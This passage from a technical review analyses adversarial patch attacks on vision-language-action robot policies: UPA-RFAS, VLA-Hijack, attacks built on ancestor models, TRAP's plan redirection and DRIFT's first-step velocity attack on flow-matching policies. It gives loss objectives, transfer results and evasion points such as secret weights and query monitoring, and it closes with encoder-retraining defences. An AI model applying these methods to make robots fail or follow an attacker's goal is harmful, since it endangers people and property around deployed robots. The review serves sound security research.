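The bound also does not show whether the robot fails. In an October 2026 study that attacks OpenVLA through the vision-language model it came from, Pang and colleagues followed a patch's effect through the network. The clean and patched features were more alike after the first layer of the language backbone than at the projector's output, because attention had mixed the disturbed cells with many undisturbed ones. They became less alike again in deeper layers. By the end, the optimised patch had changed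 the action by an average distance of about 0.73, compared with 0.65 for a random patch (calculated from the similarity scores in the study). These distances differ by about 12%, but success on the Spatial tasks differed much more, at 39.0% with the optimised patch and 66.2% with the random one.

### The losses in UPA-RFAS

The attacker maximises a weighted sum of four losses, all computed on the surrogate:

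$$\mathcal{J} = \mathcal{L}_1 + \lambda_{\text{con}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} + \lambda_{\text{PAD}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{PAD}} + \lambda_{\text{PSM}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{PSM}}.$$

The first two are feature losses. $\mathcal{L}_1$ sums the absolute changes in all the visual features, so it rewards a large shift in any direction. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}$ is a contrastive loss like EDPA's, but it compares different images in a batch instead of different cells of one image. It rewards a patch that makes an image's clean features more similar to the patched features of other images in the batch than to its own patched features. Because it uses cosine similarity, it influences the direction of the shift more than its size.

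The attention loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{PAD}}$, applies to the language backbone. Lu and colleagues select the instruction tokens that receive the most attention on the clean image, assuming these matter most for the action. They then measure how the patch changes the share of attention each token gives to each image cell. If a token gives the patch's cells 2% of its attention on the clean image and 30% with the patch, the increase is 28 percentage points. The loss rewards this increase and requires it to exceed the largest increase at any other cell by a margin. A further term penalises extra attention to the rest of the image. This term should rarely matter, because the shares add up to one, so the rest of the image can gain attention only if the patch loses some.

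The semantic loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{PSM}}$, gives the patch a misleading meaning. Let $v$ be the average visual feature of the patch's cells, $t$ a vector for the whole instruction, and $p_1, \ldots, p_K$ vectors for short phrases such as "pick up", "open" and "left". With all vectors scaled to length one, the attacker maximises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PSM}} = \alpha \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\,v \cdot p_k/\tau} - \beta\, v \cdot t.$$

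The first term pulls the patch towards the phrases it already resembles, and the second pushes it away from the user's instruction. Lu and colleagues chose common phrases for actions and directions, hoping that different policies would represent them similarly.

Attacks on image classifiers transfer better when the attacker builds them on a network that already resists adversarial inputs, but training a large robot policy to resist them is expensive. Lu and colleagues instead imitate this resistance in the surrogate by adding faint noise to each training image. They choose the noise to reduce the feature losses, then optimise the patch to succeed despite it. The attacker needs this noise only while preparing the patch.

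### Results, and what "physical" means

Lu and colleagues tested their patches on a single OpenVLA-OFT model trained on all four LIBERO sets together, and on a group of four OpenVLA-OFT models, each trained on one set. The table compares the average task success rates under UPA-RFAS with those under the best of Wang and colleagues' output attacks.

| Victim | Setting | No patch | Best output attack | UPA-RFAS |
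|---|---|---|---|---|
| One OFT model for all sets | "Simulated" | 98.25% | 41.25% | 5.75% |
| One OFT model for all sets | "Physical" | 98.25% | 65.00% | 40.25% |
| Separate OFT models | "Simulated" | 97.00% | 60.75% | 43.50% |
| Separate OFT models | "Physical" | 97.00% | 84.50% | 61.50% |

In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, the "simulated" and "physical" settings differ in the data behind the surrogate and the patch. In the "simulated" setting, the attacker uses a version of OpenVLA trained on LIBERO's Long tasks. In the "physical" setting, the attacker uses the base OpenVLA model and recordings of real robots from the BridgeData V2 dataset. The victims run in the LIBERO simulator in both settings, so their success rates without a patch are identical. The paper's supplement suggests that smoothing and mechanical slack in real robots help to explain the weaker "physical" results, but these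 cannot explain a difference between two sets of simulator runs. A more likely reason is that a patch optimised on real scenes is less suited to simulated ones.

In a separate real-robot test described in the supplement, the robot failed every trial, but the test covered only three tasks with three repetitions and included no comparison with a random patch. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* provides stronger evidence that printed patches work. Its 18-centimetre-wide patch reduced a real arm's success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials per condition. However, the attacker had grey-box access to the policy, so the test provides little evidence about transfer.

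The feature attack's advantage appears only when the patch has to transfer to another model. On OpenVLA itself, the strongest output attack reduced success to zero in both settings, while UPA-RFAS left it at 0.5% and 2.75%. The Intermediate Level Attack on image classifiers showed the same pattern in 2019.

On the separate OFT models, even this advantage depends on the task. With the surrogate trained on Long tasks, UPA-RFAS and several output attacks reduced success on those tasks to 3% or 4%. On the other three task sets, average success was 57% with UPA-RFAS and about 80% with UADA, the output attack that pushes numbers to the far end of their range. An output attack can evidently transfer to a different kind of action head when the tasks stay the same.

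The main comparison doesn't include a random patch. Xu and colleagues put a patch of random noise in each of OpenVLA-OFT's two camera images and measured a 14.3% failure rate. In the "physical" setting, the output attacks made the separate models fail in 10% to 16% of trials, so they may have been no more effective than random noise. UPA-RFAS made them fail in 38.5% of trials, which is hard to attribute to covering part of the image.

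### Which of the losses matter

Lu and colleagues removed one component at a time and attacked the separate OFT models again in the "physical" setting. A higher robot success rate means a weaker attack.

| Version of the attack | Task success |
|---|---|
| Full attack | 61.50% |
| Without the protective noise | 62.25% |
| Without the attention loss | 62.50% |
| Without the semantic loss | 63.50% |
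| Without $\mathcal{L}_1$ | 64.00% |
| Without the contrastive loss | 70.75% |
| Without both feature losses | 85.75% |

The feature losses produce nearly all of the attack's effect. Without them, the attack is no better than the best output attack, which left success at 84.5%. Most of the other changes are too small to interpret, because with 400 trials per figure, differences of two or three points can easily arise by chance. The contrastive loss is the only single loss with a clear effect, which supports the idea that the direction of a feature shift matters more than its size. However, removing it made the patch much weaker on the Spatial tasks but stronger on the Object tasks.

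Another test casts doubt on the semantic loss. Task success rose to 71.25% when Lu and colleagues used only action phrases, and to 75% when they used only direction phrases. They conclude that the attack needs both kinds. But both versions were weaker attacks than the one with no semantic loss, which left task success at 63.5%. Either an incomplete list of phrases leads the optimisation to a worse patch, or patches vary a lot from one optimisation to the next. If they vary that much, the smaller differences in the table are even less meaningful.

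### VLA-Hijack and the robot's view of its own arm

In May 2026, Fu and colleagues argued that policies share a more specific trait, the need to find their own arm in the camera image before they can plan a movement. They call this "visual proprioception", although it depends on the camera and not on joint sensors. Their attack, VLA-Hijack, tries to hide the real arm from the policy and make the patch look like an arm instead.

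The first part of the attack makes the image features unlike their normal values. If $z_i$ is the clean feature of cell $i$ and $z'_i$ the feature with the patch present, the attacker minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{suppress}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i \cos(z'_i, z_i)}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The weight $w_i$ is larger for cells that receive more attention in the visual encoder's last layer. Fu and colleagues found that these cells lie mainly on the arm. The second part changes the features of the patch's own cells, pulling them alternately towards words such as "robot" and "claw" and towards the average feature of the real arm. Optimising for both at once made the attack weaker, apparently because the two aims require different changes to the pixels.

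Fu and colleagues built a patch on the OpenVLA version for Spatial tasks and tested it on 11 other models. The average failure rate was 61.64%, compared with 37.53% for the best output attack. The results varied widely, so the table gives a separate average for each of the three policy families, calculated from the failure rates for each model.

| Victims | No patch | Random noise | UADA | VLA-Hijack |
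|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (three other versions) | 28.7% | 33.5% | 96.2% | 99.9% |
| UniVLA (four versions) | 5.1% | 6.9% | 18.4% | 73.6% |
| CronusVLA (four versions) | 8.3% | 9.6% | 12.7% | 21.1% |

VLA-Hijack's clearest success is on UniVLA, where output attacks mostly failed. UniVLA represents actions differently from OpenVLA, but both are built on the same vision-language model. On CronusVLA, which uses several camera frames and outputs continuous actions, the failure rate was only about 11 points higher with the patch than with noise. Fu and colleagues do not explain why the patch is less effective on CronusVLA.

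Transfer can also vary greatly within a family. The patch made three UniVLA versions fail in 81% to 100% of trials, but the version for Goal tasks failed in only 25%. The four models differ only in the tasks used for their final training, so final training can affect transfer as much as a shared ancestor does. A patch built on the Goal version itself made it fail in only 63.8% of trials, so it also seems harder to attack in general.

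The attack depends little on simulated training images. When Fu and colleagues built the patch on the base OpenVLA model with real robot images from BridgeData V2, the failure rates were 99.8% for OpenVLA, 73.5% for UniVLA and 17.8% for CronusVLA. Under the best output attack in that test, OpenVLA had a 40% failure rate.

These results show that VLA-Hijack transfers well between related policies, but they are weaker evidence for the explanation about the arm. Removing the suppression loss made the attack nearly useless, which Fu and colleagues take as support for that explanation. However, the loss covers every cell of the image and only gives extra weight to the arm, so removing it also removes the general feature attack, which the UPA-RFAS results had already shown to be important. A better test would compare equal weights with weights that favour the arm. If the arm's features do matter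 most, defenders can also use them, by checking whether they agree with the joint sensors.

### Attacking a policy through its ancestor

UPA-RFAS and VLA-Hijack both require a surrogate robot policy. Pang and colleagues asked whether an attacker could instead use only the public vision-language model that the victim policy is built on. OpenVLA and UniVLA, for example, are both built on Prismatic-7B. Further training on robot data changes this model, but robot datasets are much smaller and narrower than the original training data, so many of the original features may remain.

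Their first loss attacks the projected visual tokens. It combines a contrastive term like EDPA's with the plain cosine similarity between each token and its clean version. If a patch reduced all the similarities in EDPA's fraction $q_i$ by the same amount, the fraction and the contrastive term would stay the same, but the cosine term would still change.

The other loss uses the logit lens to target a middle layer of the language backbone. A language model ends by comparing its last hidden state with a stored vector for every word. The logit lens makes the same comparison with a hidden state from a middle layer. If the state at an image position matches the vector for "bowl", the model has probably represented a bowl there. For each instruction, Pang and colleagues list the relevant object, attributes and spatial relation, and optimise the patch to lower the scores of those words. The image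 tokens come before the instruction in Prismatic's input and cannot draw information from it, so the instruction only determines which words the attacker tries to suppress.

The joint attack starts with the visual loss and adds the word loss only after the visual features have moved far enough from normal. On the Spatial tasks, this reduced OpenVLA's success rate to 39.0%, compared with 47.0% when the attack used both losses from the start.

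Pang and colleagues also built patches on two other vision-language models to test whether the ancestor matters. LLaVA-1.5 shares OpenVLA's type of language backbone but has a different visual encoder. PaliGemma has a different language backbone and uses a SigLIP encoder without DINOv2.

| Patch on OpenVLA | Average task success |
|---|---|
| None | 68.75% |
| Random noise | 48.98% |
| Built on PaliGemma | 48.73% |
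| Built on LLaVA-1.5 | 43.78% |
| Built on Prismatic, the direct ancestor | 33.20% |

The direct ancestor gives by far the strongest attack, while attacks made with PaliGemma work no better than noise. A similar encoder is evidently not enough for strong transfer, since PaliGemma and OpenVLA both use SigLIP. A shared type of language backbone is not enough either. The study tested only three surrogates, which differ in several ways, so it cannot show which shared part matters most.

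Random noise also produces more than half of the fall from 68.75% to 33.2%. Pang and colleagues placed their patches at random positions, where they could cover the objects, while Lu and colleagues avoided this. The optimised content accounts for the remaining 16 points. On UniVLA, it accounts for about 22 points, as success was 67.55% with noise and 45.95% with the joint attack.

An attacker does not need images of the victim's surroundings. In the simulator, patches built with BridgeData V2 worked about as well as patches built with LIBERO images. The BridgeData V2 patches left OpenVLA with a 32.9% success rate and UniVLA with 46.85%.

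### Redirecting the plan of a related model

Some newer policies produce a short plan before they act. MolmoAct predicts a path for the gripper, GraspVLA predicts a box around the target object, and InstructVLA writes the next subtask in words. *TRAP* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses patches to change these plans. In one test of this targeted attack, the user asks for a carrot and the attacker tries to make the robot pick up a knife.

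Like a feature vector, the plan lies between the input and the action, but it is a sequence of tokens. Huang and colleagues first tested how much the plan affects the robot's actions by giving GraspVLA the plan for one object and the instruction for another. The robot completed the task in the plan 94.2% of the time and never completed the task in the instruction. They then optimised patches to make the model produce a chosen plan, a chosen action or both. In this table, ASR is the share of trials in which the robot completes the attacker's task, which is much harder to achieve than making the robot fail.

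| Target of the loss | MolmoAct | GraspVLA | InstructVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action only | 9.68% | 0.00% | 6.77% |
| Plan only | 49.52% | 69.04% | 4.03% |
| Plan and action | 48.06% | 75.84% | 33.71% |

On MolmoAct and GraspVLA, the intermediate plan is a far better target than the action. On InstructVLA, the attacker had to target both, because the model often wrote the attacker's plan but then repeated the same movements without completing it. A printed patch, used as a tablecloth with objects on top, made a real robot running GraspVLA complete the attacker's task in 19 of 50 trials, though the attacker had full access to the model.

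The patches transferred only partly to closely related models. Patches built on a MolmoAct checkpoint with extra robot training succeeded in 48.05% of trials on that checkpoint and 18.39% on the version without the extra training. On InstructVLA, the attack success rate fell from 33.10% to 9.20% when the attacked model also received the robot's own state as an input. Some of the effect did transfer, since random noise succeeded in only about 1% of trials on MolmoAct and 3% on InstructVLA.

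Huang and colleagues warn that attackers could use a public checkpoint to attack a company's private fine-tuned version. Their MolmoAct experiment tested attacks in the opposite direction, from the more specialised model to the more general one, so it makes the threat plausible but does not measure how well attacks from a public model to a private one would work.

### Weak transfer to π0 and π0.5

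Patches made using OpenVLA have little effect on π0, which is built on a different vision-language model and produces actions by flow matching. UPA-RFAS reduced π0's success from 92% to 86% in the "simulated" setting and 83.5% in the "physical" one. The best output attacks reduced it to 88.5% and 89%, respectively. The tests again included no random patch for comparison, and Pang and colleagues found that noise alone lowered success by two points on the related π0.5.

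Developers built π0.5 from PaliGemma, but patches that Pang and colleagues optimised on PaliGemma lowered π0.5's success rate only slightly more than random noise did. The rate was between 92.2% and 93.9% with the patches and 94.6% with random noise. Pang and colleagues suggest that training π0.5 changed a large part of PaliGemma, so the original features may no longer be a good guide for attacking π0.5. They suggest that the repeated steps of flow matching may also smooth out disturbances before they reach the action.

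Their experiment cannot separate these explanations, and one result fits neither very well. A UADA patch, which attacks the model's output, did more damage to π0.5 than the feature attacks built on its direct ancestor, even though the UADA patch was built on OpenVLA, which is not an ancestor of π0.5. It reduced success to 87.7% with LIBERO images and 82.9% with BridgeData V2. Smoothing cannot be a complete defence, because Tae and Lee's patches succeed almost every time on the flow-matching model they were built on, though they transfer weakly between π0 and π0.5 (24.7% onto π0 and 8.9% onto π0.5).

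### Keeping fine-tuned weights secret

If a company trains a public model further on its own data, keeping the new weights private only partly protects robots that run policies like OpenVLA. An attacker with OpenVLA's weights can reduce its success rate to zero, while an attacker with only the earlier model it was built on can reduce it to about 33%. A robot that fails two tasks in three is still not usable. Keeping the weights private also doesn't prevent failures that occur because the patch covers part of the view.

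The protection is even weaker if the company started from a public robot policy instead of a vision-language model. The OFT model whose success rate fell from 98.25% to 5.75% was a further-trained version of OpenVLA, and the attacker needed only another version of OpenVLA. VLA-Hijack had similar results on other OpenVLA versions.

Hiding which ancestor the policy came from would help more, since a patch built on the wrong one did little better than noise. But only a few vision-language models are popular for robots, so an attacker could prepare a patch for each and try them in turn. Pang and colleagues note that the attacker never has to query the victim, so monitoring requests to the policy would not reveal the preparation.

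*Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that if attacks transfer poorly between architectures, using several architectures may offer some natural protection. If a company ran two unrelated policies in its fleet, any one patch might then work on only some of its robots. But the strong transfer from OpenVLA to UniVLA shows that policies with different action formats may still be too closely related to give this protection.

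A developer can measure the risk by building patches on the ancestor and testing them on the private policy. Pang and colleagues suggest keeping a shared collection of such patches for each ancestor. The measured risk depends on how strong the attacks are. EDPA, which Pang and colleagues adapted to Prismatic, left OpenVLA with a 46.2% success rate, only slightly lower than random noise did. A developer who tested only EDPA would have concluded that keeping the policy private protected it, but the joint attack reduced success to 33.2% on the same weights.

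Patches built on other models rarely make π0.5 fail, so it is one of the policies in these studies that would benefit most from having secret weights. But its weights are public, so an attacker can optimise a patch on π0.5 itself.

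## 2026: attacking the denoising process of flow-matching policies

In August 2026, Tae and Lee presented DRIFT, a small patch that made π0 and π0.5 fail almost every task they could normally do. They called the robustness of these flow-matching policies "largely illusory". The policies had seemed hard to attack, partly because patches made on other models rarely make them fail, and a 2025 benchmark had added to that impression. In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested several policies on LIBERO under 17 kinds of disturbance to the image, instruction, surroundings or movement. On average, π0's success rate was 27.9 percentage points higher than OpenVLA's and 5.1 points higher than that of π0-FAST, the version of π0 with discrete action tokens.

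The two findings are compatible because Guo and colleagues did not optimise their disturbances, such as dead pixels, a tilted camera, synonyms and a push on the arm, against the model. Their results therefore show how robust π0 is to accidental disturbances, but are little evidence of how robust it is to deliberate attacks.

Even for ordinary disturbances, π0's lead over OpenVLA is smaller than it looks, because π0 also performs better without them. It succeeded in 96.0% of undisturbed trials and 62.6% of disturbed ones, keeping about 65% of its normal success rate. OpenVLA averaged 34.4% under disturbance, which is about 45% of its normal rate if that was the 76.5% that Wang and colleagues measured. The lead also varied by disturbance. With heavy random noise over the image, π0 succeeded in 51.4% of trials and OpenVLA in 0.8%, but with dead pixels the two were almost equal (20.8% and 21.6%).

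Guo and colleagues attribute π0's lead over π0-FAST to how it generates actions, since both use the same vision-language model. The 5.1-point gap is weak evidence for this, because π0-FAST may be less reliable even without a disturbance. In a further test, π0's lead grew as the noise became stronger, which is better evidence.

### From noise to action in ten steps

π0 produces a chunk of 50 future actions at a time. According to *π0* (2024), which introduced the model, the policy starts from random noise $A^0$ in the shape of a chunk and repeatedly applies

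$$A^{\tau+0.1} = A^{\tau} + 0.1\, v(A^{\tau}, o).$$

Here $\tau$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished chunk), $o$ is the observation (images, instruction and proprioception), and $v$ is the velocity, the direction in which the network moves the unfinished chunk.

The network learns the velocity from recorded robot actions. Training mixes a recorded chunk $A$ with random noise $\epsilon$ to get $A^{\tau} = \tau A + (1-\tau)\epsilon$, and teaches the network to output $A - \epsilon$, the straight path from the noise to the action. (*π0* prints this difference with the opposite sign, which does not fit its own rule for combining the steps.)

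To see what happens to an early error, suppose that an action is a single number and that something raises the first velocity by 1. The unfinished action is then off by 0.1. Later velocities depend on the unfinished action, so they change as well. If each unit of error raises the next velocity by 1, the error grows by 10% at each of the nine remaining steps:

$$0.1 \times 1.1^9 \approx 0.24.$$

If each unit of error lowers the next velocity by 1, the error shrinks instead:

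$$0.1 \times 0.9^9 \approx 0.04.$$

Which of these happens depends on what the policy has learned. If an observation allowed only one correct action $a$, a perfectly trained network would always output the velocity $(a - A^{\tau})/(1-\tau)$, which points straight at $a$. The last step runs from $\tau = 0.9$ to $1$, so the policy would move by $a - A^{\tau}$ and arrive at $a$ despite any earlier error. But a robot can often do a task in several ways, such as grasping a bowl from the left or the right. An early error can then move the policy towards a different action, and the later steps complete that action instead of correcting the error.

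Repeated steps can therefore smooth out a disturbance, as Pang and colleagues suggest for π0.5, or enlarge it, as An, Luo and colleagues argued in *FlowHijack* (2026). Their attack uses a backdoor, planted during training, that corrupts the velocity only during the early steps, and the later steps then enlarge the error. A patch, by contrast, usually stays in view throughout. π0 processes the image and the instruction once per chunk and reuses the results at every step, so a patch can disturb the velocity at all ten steps.

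### A precursor on diffusion policies

Diffusion policies also turn noise into actions step by step, but at each step the network predicts the noise to remove. In *Diffusion Policy Attacker*, Chen, Xue and Chen (2024) picked one step at random for each update of the attack and maximised the error in the noise prediction there, rather than running the whole chain and maximising the error in the final action. They also tried a targeted version, which pulls the policy towards a fixed wrong action.

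They compared the methods on Lift, a simulated task of picking up a block. Each method added faint noise to the camera images. The policy succeeded in every trial without an attack, and also in every trial with random noise.

| What the loss measures | Time, untargeted | Task success, untargeted | Task success, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final action, full chain | about 70 s | 100% | 52% |
| Final action, chain shortened to 8 steps | about 6.5 s | 90% | 24% |
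| Noise prediction at one random step | about 1.8 s | 62% | 2% |

The attack was faster and stronger when the loss covered a shorter denoising chain. Chen and colleagues suspect that the randomness in the full chain makes the final action a poor target. They also found that successful attacks moved the output vector of the policy's image encoder much further than random noise did. Their loss does not include this vector, so the attack disturbed the visual features in the course of changing the noise prediction.

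### The DRIFT objective

DRIFT applies a similar idea to flow matching, but always uses the first step. At that point, the clean and attacked runs still have the same noise $\epsilon$, so any difference in velocity comes from the patch. If $o^+$ is the observation with the patch, the attacker maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left\| v(\epsilon, o^+) - v(\epsilon, o) \right\|^2,$$

averaged over many observations. The first velocity is an intermediate result, since the policy takes nine more steps before it has an action. It is also cheap to attack. A loss on the final action requires the attacker to compute gradients through all ten steps at every update, and this loss requires only one.

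The attacker needs white-box access to prepare the patch, but does not change the model. Tae and Lee optimised each patch on 696 wrist-camera images from the Spatial tasks. They then pasted it unchanged into the bottom centre of the wrist-camera image, over the gripper, in all four LIBERO sets. On π0, the patch measures 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the image, which Tae and Lee equate to a sticker 2 to 3 centimetres wide. On π0.5, they needed 64 by 64 pixels, about 8%.

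The camera moves with the gripper, so a sticker on the gripper would appear in nearly the same place in every frame, which should make a physical attack easier. But all the tests were in simulation, so the effects of printing, lighting and glare are unknown.

### Results on π0 and π0.5

Tae and Lee compared DRIFT with a random patch, an embedding attack (EDPA) and an output attack (UADA), which they adapted to maximise the change in the final action chunk. The table gives averages over the four LIBERO sets and three random seeds. "Action change" is the average difference between the policy's actions with and without the patch, as a share of the largest possible difference. On π0, EDPA's patch was 64 pixels wide and the others were 32, because EDPA did not work at 32 pixels.

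| Patch | π0, relative ASR | π0, action change | π0.5, relative ASR | π0.5, action change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.7% | 3.6% | 6.5% | 2.7% |
| Output attack (UADA) | 13.2% | 4.3% | 30.5% | 3.9% |
| Embedding attack (EDPA) | 25.3% | 5.4% | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| DRIFT | 99.8% | 8.5% | 99.3% | 20.0% |

A random patch the same size as DRIFT's did little, so covering part of the view cannot explain DRIFT's results. EDPA's 25.3% on π0 is harder to interpret because Tae and Lee did not test a random patch of that size on π0. On π0.5, EDPA caused fewer failures than random pixels.

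The output attack's results on π0.5 varied widely between seeds. On the Spatial tasks, its relative ASR averaged 34.7% with a standard deviation of 46.2 points. Three results can only have this average and spread if one patch stopped almost every task and the other two stopped almost none. An output attack can therefore defeat π0.5 with a patch of this size, but its search usually fails to find an effective one, while DRIFT found one with every seed.

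The failures follow a pattern that Tae and Lee call a phantom grasp. In five episodes they examined closely, the attacked robot closed its gripper within the first seven control steps, while the unattacked robot waited until about step 46. The arm kept moving, but its closest approach to the object averaged 18.6 centimetres. This helps explain how changing π0's actions by an average of only 8.5% can make it fail nearly every task. The percentage is averaged over the seven numbers in an action, so completely reversing the gripper command and leaving the other six unchanged would count as a change of only 14.3%.

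Tae and Lee also looked at attention inside π0 during one failed attempt to pick up a bowl. The part of the image under the patch received 28% to 33% of the attention from the word "bowl", compared with 1.7% without the patch. EDPA patches attracted attention on OpenVLA in a similar way, although neither attack includes attention in its loss. DRIFT thus disturbs the features π0 computes from the image and the instruction, as well as the velocity DRIFT targets.

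The patch needs fairly strong colours or contrast. When Tae and Lee allowed each pixel to differ from the starting patch by at most 5% of the brightness range, relative ASR was no higher than 8.2%. At 10%, it rose to 97%. A greyscale patch, which blends in with the dark gripper, needed about twice as large a change as a coloured one.

DRIFT makes the robot fail without controlling what it does instead. In *Test-time Adversarial Takeover*, Yin, Chai and colleagues (2026) showed that an attacker with white-box access can also steer diffusion and flow-matching policies by switching between prepared patches that each push the robot in a different direction. Human operators used the patches to reach their chosen goals in all four tasks, including one with a physical wheeled robot.

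### Why attack only one step?

Tae and Lee first optimised a separate patch for each of the ten denoising steps. Patches for any one of the first six steps made the policy fail almost every task, while patches for any of the last four had almost no effect. The first step is therefore not uniquely vulnerable, but Tae and Lee chose it because attacking it takes the least computation and leaves the most time for an error to grow.

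To check whether errors grow, Tae and Lee used the patched image at only one denoising step and the clean image at the other nine. After an early disturbance, the difference in velocity first shrank and then grew about threefold, so smoothing and amplification both occurred. They do not report whether such a brief disturbance makes the robot fail. In the main experiments, the patch was present at all ten steps, so the patch's success does not depend on an early error growing by itself.

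On π0, a loss that covered several early steps worked worse than one that covered only the first. Relative ASR fell from 99.8% with the first step alone to 77.5% with the first three and 79.7% with the first five. Results with three steps varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 27.7 points on the Goal tasks, so the difference between three and five steps means little.

Tae and Lee's explanation is gradient conflict. The gradient of a sum of losses is the sum of their gradients, and two steps may call for opposite changes to the same pixel. The cosine similarity between the gradients of the first and last steps was about −0.35, so the two partly oppose each other. If both gradients have length 1, their sum has length

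$$\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2 + 2 \times (-0.35)} = \sqrt{1.3} \approx 1.14.$$

Two gradients in full agreement would add up to 2, so the sum keeps only about 57% of their combined length.

This example compares the two ends of the process. The first three steps conflict much less with one another, as the next table shows. The table comes from a further test in which Tae and Lee also used PCGrad, a method that removes from each gradient the part that opposes another.

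| Steps in the loss | Gradient length kept | ASR, plain sum | ASR with PCGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 3 | 94% | 92% | 100% |
| First 5 | 88% | 77% | 100% |
| All 10 | 45% | 14.9% | 30.9% |

With three steps, the sum loses only 6% of its length. This loss alone would not matter, because the attack uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel. Conflict between the steps' gradients can weaken the patch only by changing some of these signs. For example, if the first step's gradient at a pixel is +0.3 and a later step's is −0.5, their sum is −0.2, so the attacker darkens a pixel that the first step alone would have brightened.

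The PCGrad results support the explanation more strongly than the cosines do, since removing the conflict restored the attack to 100% with three and five steps. But with all ten steps, the attack reached only 30.9% even with PCGrad. Some conflict remained, and four of the ten steps are poor targets even on their own. The plain three-step attack scored 92% in this experiment but 77.5% in the main one, a difference that Tae and Lee do not discuss.

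### Little transfer between π0 and π0.5

DRIFT patches transfer weakly between the two models, with a relative ASR of 8.9% from π0 to π0.5 and 24.7% from π0.5 to π0 at 64 pixels. A random patch of this size scored 6.5% on π0.5, so the patch from π0 did little more than block part of the view. From π0.5 to π0, the effect was strongest on the Long tasks, at 41.4%, but without a random-patch result on π0, it is again hard to tell how much of this comes from the optimisation.

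Tae and Lee conclude that the two models share a weakness in the early steps but that each needs its own patch.

### Using the whole path

Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Flow-Matching Embodied Policies with Trajectory-Coupled Adversarial Perturbations*, attacked π0.5 with a loss that covers every denoising step, and found that covering every step made the attack more effective. Their attacker has white-box access and controls the camera feed. Each time the robot plans its next five actions, the attacker computes new faint noise for the image.

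The main part of the loss is the change in those five actions. A second part adds up the changes in velocity along the whole path, which has five steps in this experiment. In simplified form, the attacker maximises

$$\left\| a_{\text{adv}} - a_{\text{clean}} \right\| + \lambda\, \frac{1}{5} \sum_{k=1}^{5} \left\| v_k^{\text{adv}} - v_k^{\text{clean}} \right\|.$$

Pan and colleagues compared this attack with an otherwise identical one in which $\lambda$ is zero. The table shows by how many percentage points each attack lowered the task success rate. The limit is the largest change allowed to any pixel, in brightness levels out of 255.

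| LIBERO Spatial task | Limit | Final actions only | Final actions and path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 3 levels | 98 | 98 |
| Task 1 | 2 levels | 87 | 91 |
| Task 1 | 1 level | 17 | 38 |
| Task 2 | 2 levels | 22 | 35 |
| Task 3 | 2 levels | 43 | 47 |
| Task 2 | 1 level | 0 | 2 |
| Task 3 | 1 level | 0 | 5 |

The path term made a clear difference to task success mainly when the attacker could barely change the image, but its effect on the robot's actions was more consistent. On task 1, it increased the change in the actions by 36% at three levels, 52% at two and 129% at one. Pan and colleagues tested these increases for statistical significance, but not the differences in task success, which come from only eight or nine seeds per condition. They limit their conclusion to this one model.

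Including every denoising step helped Pan and colleagues' attack but hurt Tae and Lee's. These results do not necessarily conflict, because the two groups made different comparisons. Pan and colleagues added the path to a loss on the final actions and did not try the first step alone. Tae and Lee compared the first step with longer stretches of the path and did not combine any of them with a loss on the final actions. It is possible that adding the path improves an output attack and that the first step alone would improve it more.

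The settings also differ in ways that could affect gradient conflict. DRIFT optimises a single 32×32-pixel patch, with only 3,072 adjustable colour values, to work on every image. Noise over a whole 224×224-pixel image has about 150,000 adjustable values, and the attacker chooses new ones for each image. This extra freedom may let the attacker disturb several steps at once without much conflict. Pan and colleagues' denoising path is also half as long, and Tae and Lee compared different numbers of steps only on π0.

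Both studies support targeting the velocity, but Pan and colleagues' results suggest that output attacks can also work on flow-matching policies. Their attack on the final actions alone almost always made the policy fail task 1 at three brightness levels, while random noise of the same strength had no effect. Running DRIFT's first-step loss with Pan and colleagues' whole-image noise would show whether targeting the rest of the denoising path makes the attack more effective.

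## Defences that retrain the model's features

Patches such as EDPA's work because a small change to the image greatly shifts the policy's internal features. A developer can retrain the model so that the same change shifts the features less. Most defences of this kind retrain only the vision encoder, so the robot needs no extra computation while it runs.

### Fine-tuning the encoder with EDPA patches

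Xu and colleagues proposed such a defence in October 2025, in the same paper as EDPA. They keep a frozen copy of the original encoder, $E_0$, and train another copy, $E$. If $x$ is a clean image and $x'$ the same image with a patch, training minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left\| E(x) - E_0(x) \right\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\left\| E(x') - E_0(x) \right\|^2.$$

The first term keeps the new encoder's features for clean images close to the original encoder's, because the language backbone is frozen and can't adapt to different ones. The second term trains the new encoder to give an attacked image the features that the original encoder gave the clean version.

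EDPA adjusts the patch to push attacked features away from clean ones, and the defence adjusts the encoder's weights to pull them back. The defence is ordinary knowledge distillation with the original encoder as the teacher, whereas Zhao and colleagues reversed the sign of the distillation loss to attack VIMA. The defence's objective is not the exact opposite of EDPA's, because EDPA compares the directions of vectors and also uses the instruction, while the defence uses only the squared distance between image features.

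Suppose a cell's clean features are (1, 0) and a patch moves them to (0.6, 0.8). Before training, the first term is zero and the second is ½ × (0.4² + 0.8²) = 0.4. If training brings the patched features back to (0.9, 0.2) but also moves the clean features to (0.95, 0.1), the total falls to about 0.03. The encoder is much harder to disturb, but its clean features are now slightly wrong, which can reduce ordinary performance somewhat.

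During training, Xu and colleagues keep improving the patch against the current encoder and restart it from random noise every 1,000 steps, so that the encoder does not learn to resist just one pattern. The table shows OpenVLA's task success rates, calculated from the failure rates they report. Before the training, success under EDPA was zero on all four sets.

| LIBERO set | No patch, before | No patch, after | EDPA, after | UADA, after |
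|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 85.9% | 82.1% | 60.6% | 34.6% |
| Object | 88.0% | 82.7% | 41.4% | 41.2% |
| Goal | 73.1% | 77.2% | 26.1% | 8.4% |
| Long | 51.9% | 51.0% | 8.8% | 2.6% |
| Average | 74.7% | 73.3% | 34.2% | 21.7% |

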